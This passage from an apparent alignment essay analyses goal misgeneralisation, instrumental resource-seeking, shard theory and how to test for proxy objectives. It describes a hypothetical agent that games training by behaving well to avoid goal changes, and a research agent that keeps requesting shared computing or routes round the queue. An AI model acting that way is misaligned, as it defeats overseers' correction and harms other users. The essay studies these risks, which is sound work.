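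The coin game fits this picture. Another commenter on the essay observes that astronomically many strange rules would have fitted the training levels in which the coin occasionally moved. The agents mostly learned to go for the coin, presumably because the strange rules were more complicated. But agents trained without those levels also generalised very well to new levels, and still ran past the coin. Success on unseen sums therefore doesn't rule out objective misgeneralisation, because an agent can generalise perfectly to new cases like those in its training and still have the wrong objective.

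Belrose and Pope also deny that there is always a fact about what a system is "really" aiming at. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. If nearly all the dots in the frog's world are flies, evolution can't select for one aim over the other. On their view it doesn't need to, because frogs only have to behave well in situations they are likely to meet. That seems right as long as those situations stay the same, but if the air were full of black pellets, the difference would matter because a frog that aimed at dots would snap at the pellets too.

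One of Belrose and Pope's own examples suggests that their case against scheming does little to rule out trouble with proxies. A hospital's planning system generates many possible plans for an operation and picks the one with the lowest predicted risk of a malpractice lawsuit. They argue that a wider search would lead it to plans that exploit quirks in the predictor, not to blackmailing the hospital. For example, it might have staff clean the operating room constantly, which is only a sub-goal of safe surgery, and never operate.

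Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. The 2026 essay on Bertrand's paradox accepts their main criticism but still treats a count as some evidence, which is weaker the less the count reflects how systems are actually trained. This position seems better, and it leaves the claim about sub-goals largely intact because Langosco and colleagues had already treated the outcome as dependent on inductive bias.

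### What decides between tied goals

The mathematics behind the Alice and Bob experiment gives one answer to what happens when two objectives earn the same reward. Imagine a model as a mixture of fixed policies, where policy i has probability wᵢ and average reward rᵢ, and the mixture's average reward is r̄. Training adjusts a score ηᵢ for each policy, which determines its probability, at the rate

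wᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

Suppose the true objective starts with probability 0.5, a proxy with 0.2 and a useless policy with 0.3. The first two earn a reward of 1 and the useless policy earns 0, so the average reward r̄ is 0.7. The score for the true objective rises at a rate of 0.5 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.15, and the proxy's rises at 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06. The true objective's score rises faster even though both earn the same reward. If their starting probabilities were swapped, the proxy's score would rise faster.

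Barzdukas and colleagues proved that this holds generally in their model, which assumes that training changes the mixture but not the policies. To the extent that real training works this way, the important question about language models is which objective they lean towards before the final stages of training. A language model trained on a great deal of human writing may lean towards doing what people want.

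### Sub-goals that nearly every task rewards

Money, computing time and access to other people's systems are useful almost everywhere, whereas keys are useful only in a game with locks. Ngo and colleagues expect agents to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward across all their tasks. Many real tasks require resources, so training may repeatedly reinforce the goal of acquiring them. The same reasoning should apply to gathering information.

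This complicates the objection from variety. Ngo and colleagues accept that training on more kinds of task removes proxies that work for only one kind. But it is much less able to remove a sub-goal that helps with nearly all of them. Varied training can discourage agents from pursuing resources as an end only if it includes plenty of tasks in which extra resources are useless or take a lot of effort to gather.

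In the same paper, Ngo and colleagues draw on a 2021 theorem by Alex Turner and co-workers, which states that for most reward functions, in a wide class of environments, the best policies tend to move towards states that keep many options open. Turner has since dismissed this work as an irrelevant counting argument. The theorem concerns the best policies for randomly chosen rewards, whereas developers choose rewards carefully and train networks that are far from optimal. However, the claim about repeated reinforcement doesn't depend on the theorem.

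Hubinger, who co-wrote the 2019 paper that described the dust-scattering robot, also worries about sub-goals of this kind. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he considers most current language models fairly well aligned. He has become less worried that learning to predict text will by itself produce a misaligned model, and has lowered his estimate of the chance that this causes a catastrophe from 5–10% to 1–5%.

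Hubinger still worries most about reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world, which in early 2024 he gave a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic. His example is Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a business. Training on such a task would reward gathering resources and influence. He also expects an agent with long-term goals to behave well during training so that nobody changes those goals, and its reward would then no longer correct them.

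In November 2025, Hubinger thought that developers had not yet done much training of this kind. Models now complete much longer tasks, but a long programming task with a checkable answer gives an agent fewer reasons to gather influence than running a company does. One commenter on Hubinger's essay agrees that selection on long tasks will make agents pursue goals more single-mindedly, but doubts that this will be enough to overcome the strong tendency towards good behaviour that models acquire from human writing. Neither Hubinger nor the commenter has measured how strong either effect is.

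### A mixture of drives

Turner and Pope's shard theory offers a less alarming picture of what training produces. According to *Shard theory*, an online introduction, a shard is a set of circuits in a network that influences behaviour in certain contexts. When a shard leads to reward, training strengthens it and makes it more likely to activate in similar circumstances. In the maze, one shard might send the agent towards a nearby key, and another might send it towards a chest when it has a key. In large networks, shards might become sophisticated enough to bargain with each other.

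On this view, an agent that values keys for their own sake is not unusual. People value friendship, food and work without reducing them all to one aim, and most don't sacrifice everything else for any one of them. A drive towards keys needn't be disastrous if other drives are strong enough to restrain it.

Ngo and colleagues also expect agents to learn several goals at once, and they hope that the good ones will prevent serious harm. They are less confident than Turner and Pope that this will last, because a strong search for ways to satisfy one goal will tend to find cases that the others don't guard against. A mixture of goals can also fail without such a search. In the earlier three-state example, an agent that valued the goal at 20 and the sub-goal at only 1.3 still stayed at the sub-goal forever.

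Some recent evidence fits shard theory. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents trained on a wider range of features pursued a wider range of objects. But their consistent choices among unfamiliar objects suggest that a mixture of learned preferences can act much like a single objective. Critics complain that shard theory explains simple reflexes and sophisticated bargaining but not how the first develops into the second. Turner has agreed that this is a substantial gap.

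### A research agent

A hypothetical research agent illustrates the argument. The agent receives questions such as whether an additive makes batteries last longer. It plans a study, obtains the resources it needs, runs the study and reports an answer. If its developers rewarded it for new discoveries, it might learn to search the data until something looked significant, a danger that Ngo and colleagues mention. In this example, the developers avoid that reward misspecification by having a second team repeat every study. The agent earns reward only if its answer holds up, with a deduction for the resources it used.

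| Sub-goal | How widely training would reinforce it | Change in use that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Get more computing time | Nearly every project | Other teams need the same computers |
| Collect more data | Nearly every project | Existing data already answer the question |
| Get a supervisor to approve the plan | Nearly every project | A hurried supervisor approves flawed plans |
| Find a clear effect | Most projects, if developers chose questions with known effects | The additive does nothing |
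| Calibrate one particular instrument | A few projects | The laboratory replaces the instrument |

Computing time is the kind of sub-goal that Ngo and colleagues worry about. Suppose that asking for more of it raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points in nine projects out of ten and makes no difference in the tenth. Each request also carries a penalty equivalent to 1 point. An agent that always asks gains an average of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 points per project. One that asks only when it helps gains 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1. Because the difference is only 0.1 points, training puts very little pressure on the agent to stop making unhelpful requests.

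Then a university starts using the agent on simpler questions, where extra computing time helps in one project out of ten. Each request for time on the shared computers delays other people's work, a loss equivalent to 20 points. The agent that always asks now averages 0.1 × 10 − 20 = −19 points per project. An agent that weighed the benefit against the delay would never ask and lose nothing.

A capable agent could read the notice explaining that the computers are shared. If it wants correct answers at a reasonable cost, it will stop asking for computing time. If it has come to want computing time itself, it may look for a way round the queue. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that over a long project, even a small difference between the intended objective and the learned one can affect many actions before anyone notices.

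The developers could try rewarding good intermediate steps as well as the final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that the evidence for this method comes mainly from mathematical reasoning, where it exposes mistakes in individual steps. It hasn't been shown to detect an agent that pursues the wrong objective throughout a long task. For the research agent, it might worsen the problem by rewarding the sub-goals directly.

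An agent that proves theorems would be easier to check than one that studies batteries, because checking the battery agent means repeating the whole study. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe mathematics as exceptional because a sound proof checker tests exactly what people want, a valid proof. The theorem-proving agent can still waste effort on unnecessary steps, but its developers can easily find out whether it has achieved its objective in any new situation.

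### Observations that would count for or against the argument

The clearest evidence for the argument would be a research agent that was trained on a correct reward and kept requesting extra computing time even though it could explain that the time was useless. Ignorance would not plausibly explain those requests. If a simple reminder reliably stopped them, that would count against the argument.

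Developers could test the claims about capacity by training models of different sizes on the same tasks, with the same small share of situations in which the sub-goal is useless. The results would count against the argument if larger models dropped the sub-goal after fewer such situations, and in its favour if they needed just as many or replaced the obvious sub-goal with a subtler one.

The range of training tasks matters too. If Ngo and colleagues are right, an agent trained on a hundred kinds of project should still gather resources it can't use, unless gathering them reduced its reward in many of those projects. If it gathered fewer than an agent trained on ten kinds, and gathering reduced reward in the same share of projects for both, that would support the objection from variety.

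Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a more systematic test. Developers would write many specific requirements, such as staying within budget or reporting that an additive has no effect, and train the agent on only some of them. Each requirement has its own threshold, so excellent performance on one can't make up for failure on another. The developers would then compare how badly the agent violates the requirements it was trained on with how badly it violates those it wasn't trained on.

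The simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements to estimate the difference to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, when violations are measured on a scale from 0 to 1 and squared. It uses ten examples of each new requirement and an equal number of examples from the training requirements, for a total of 70,120. Good results on both sets would be strong evidence against a widespread problem in that line of work. The guarantee covers only requirements drawn from the same source, so a situation that the collection doesn't represent could still expose a proxy.
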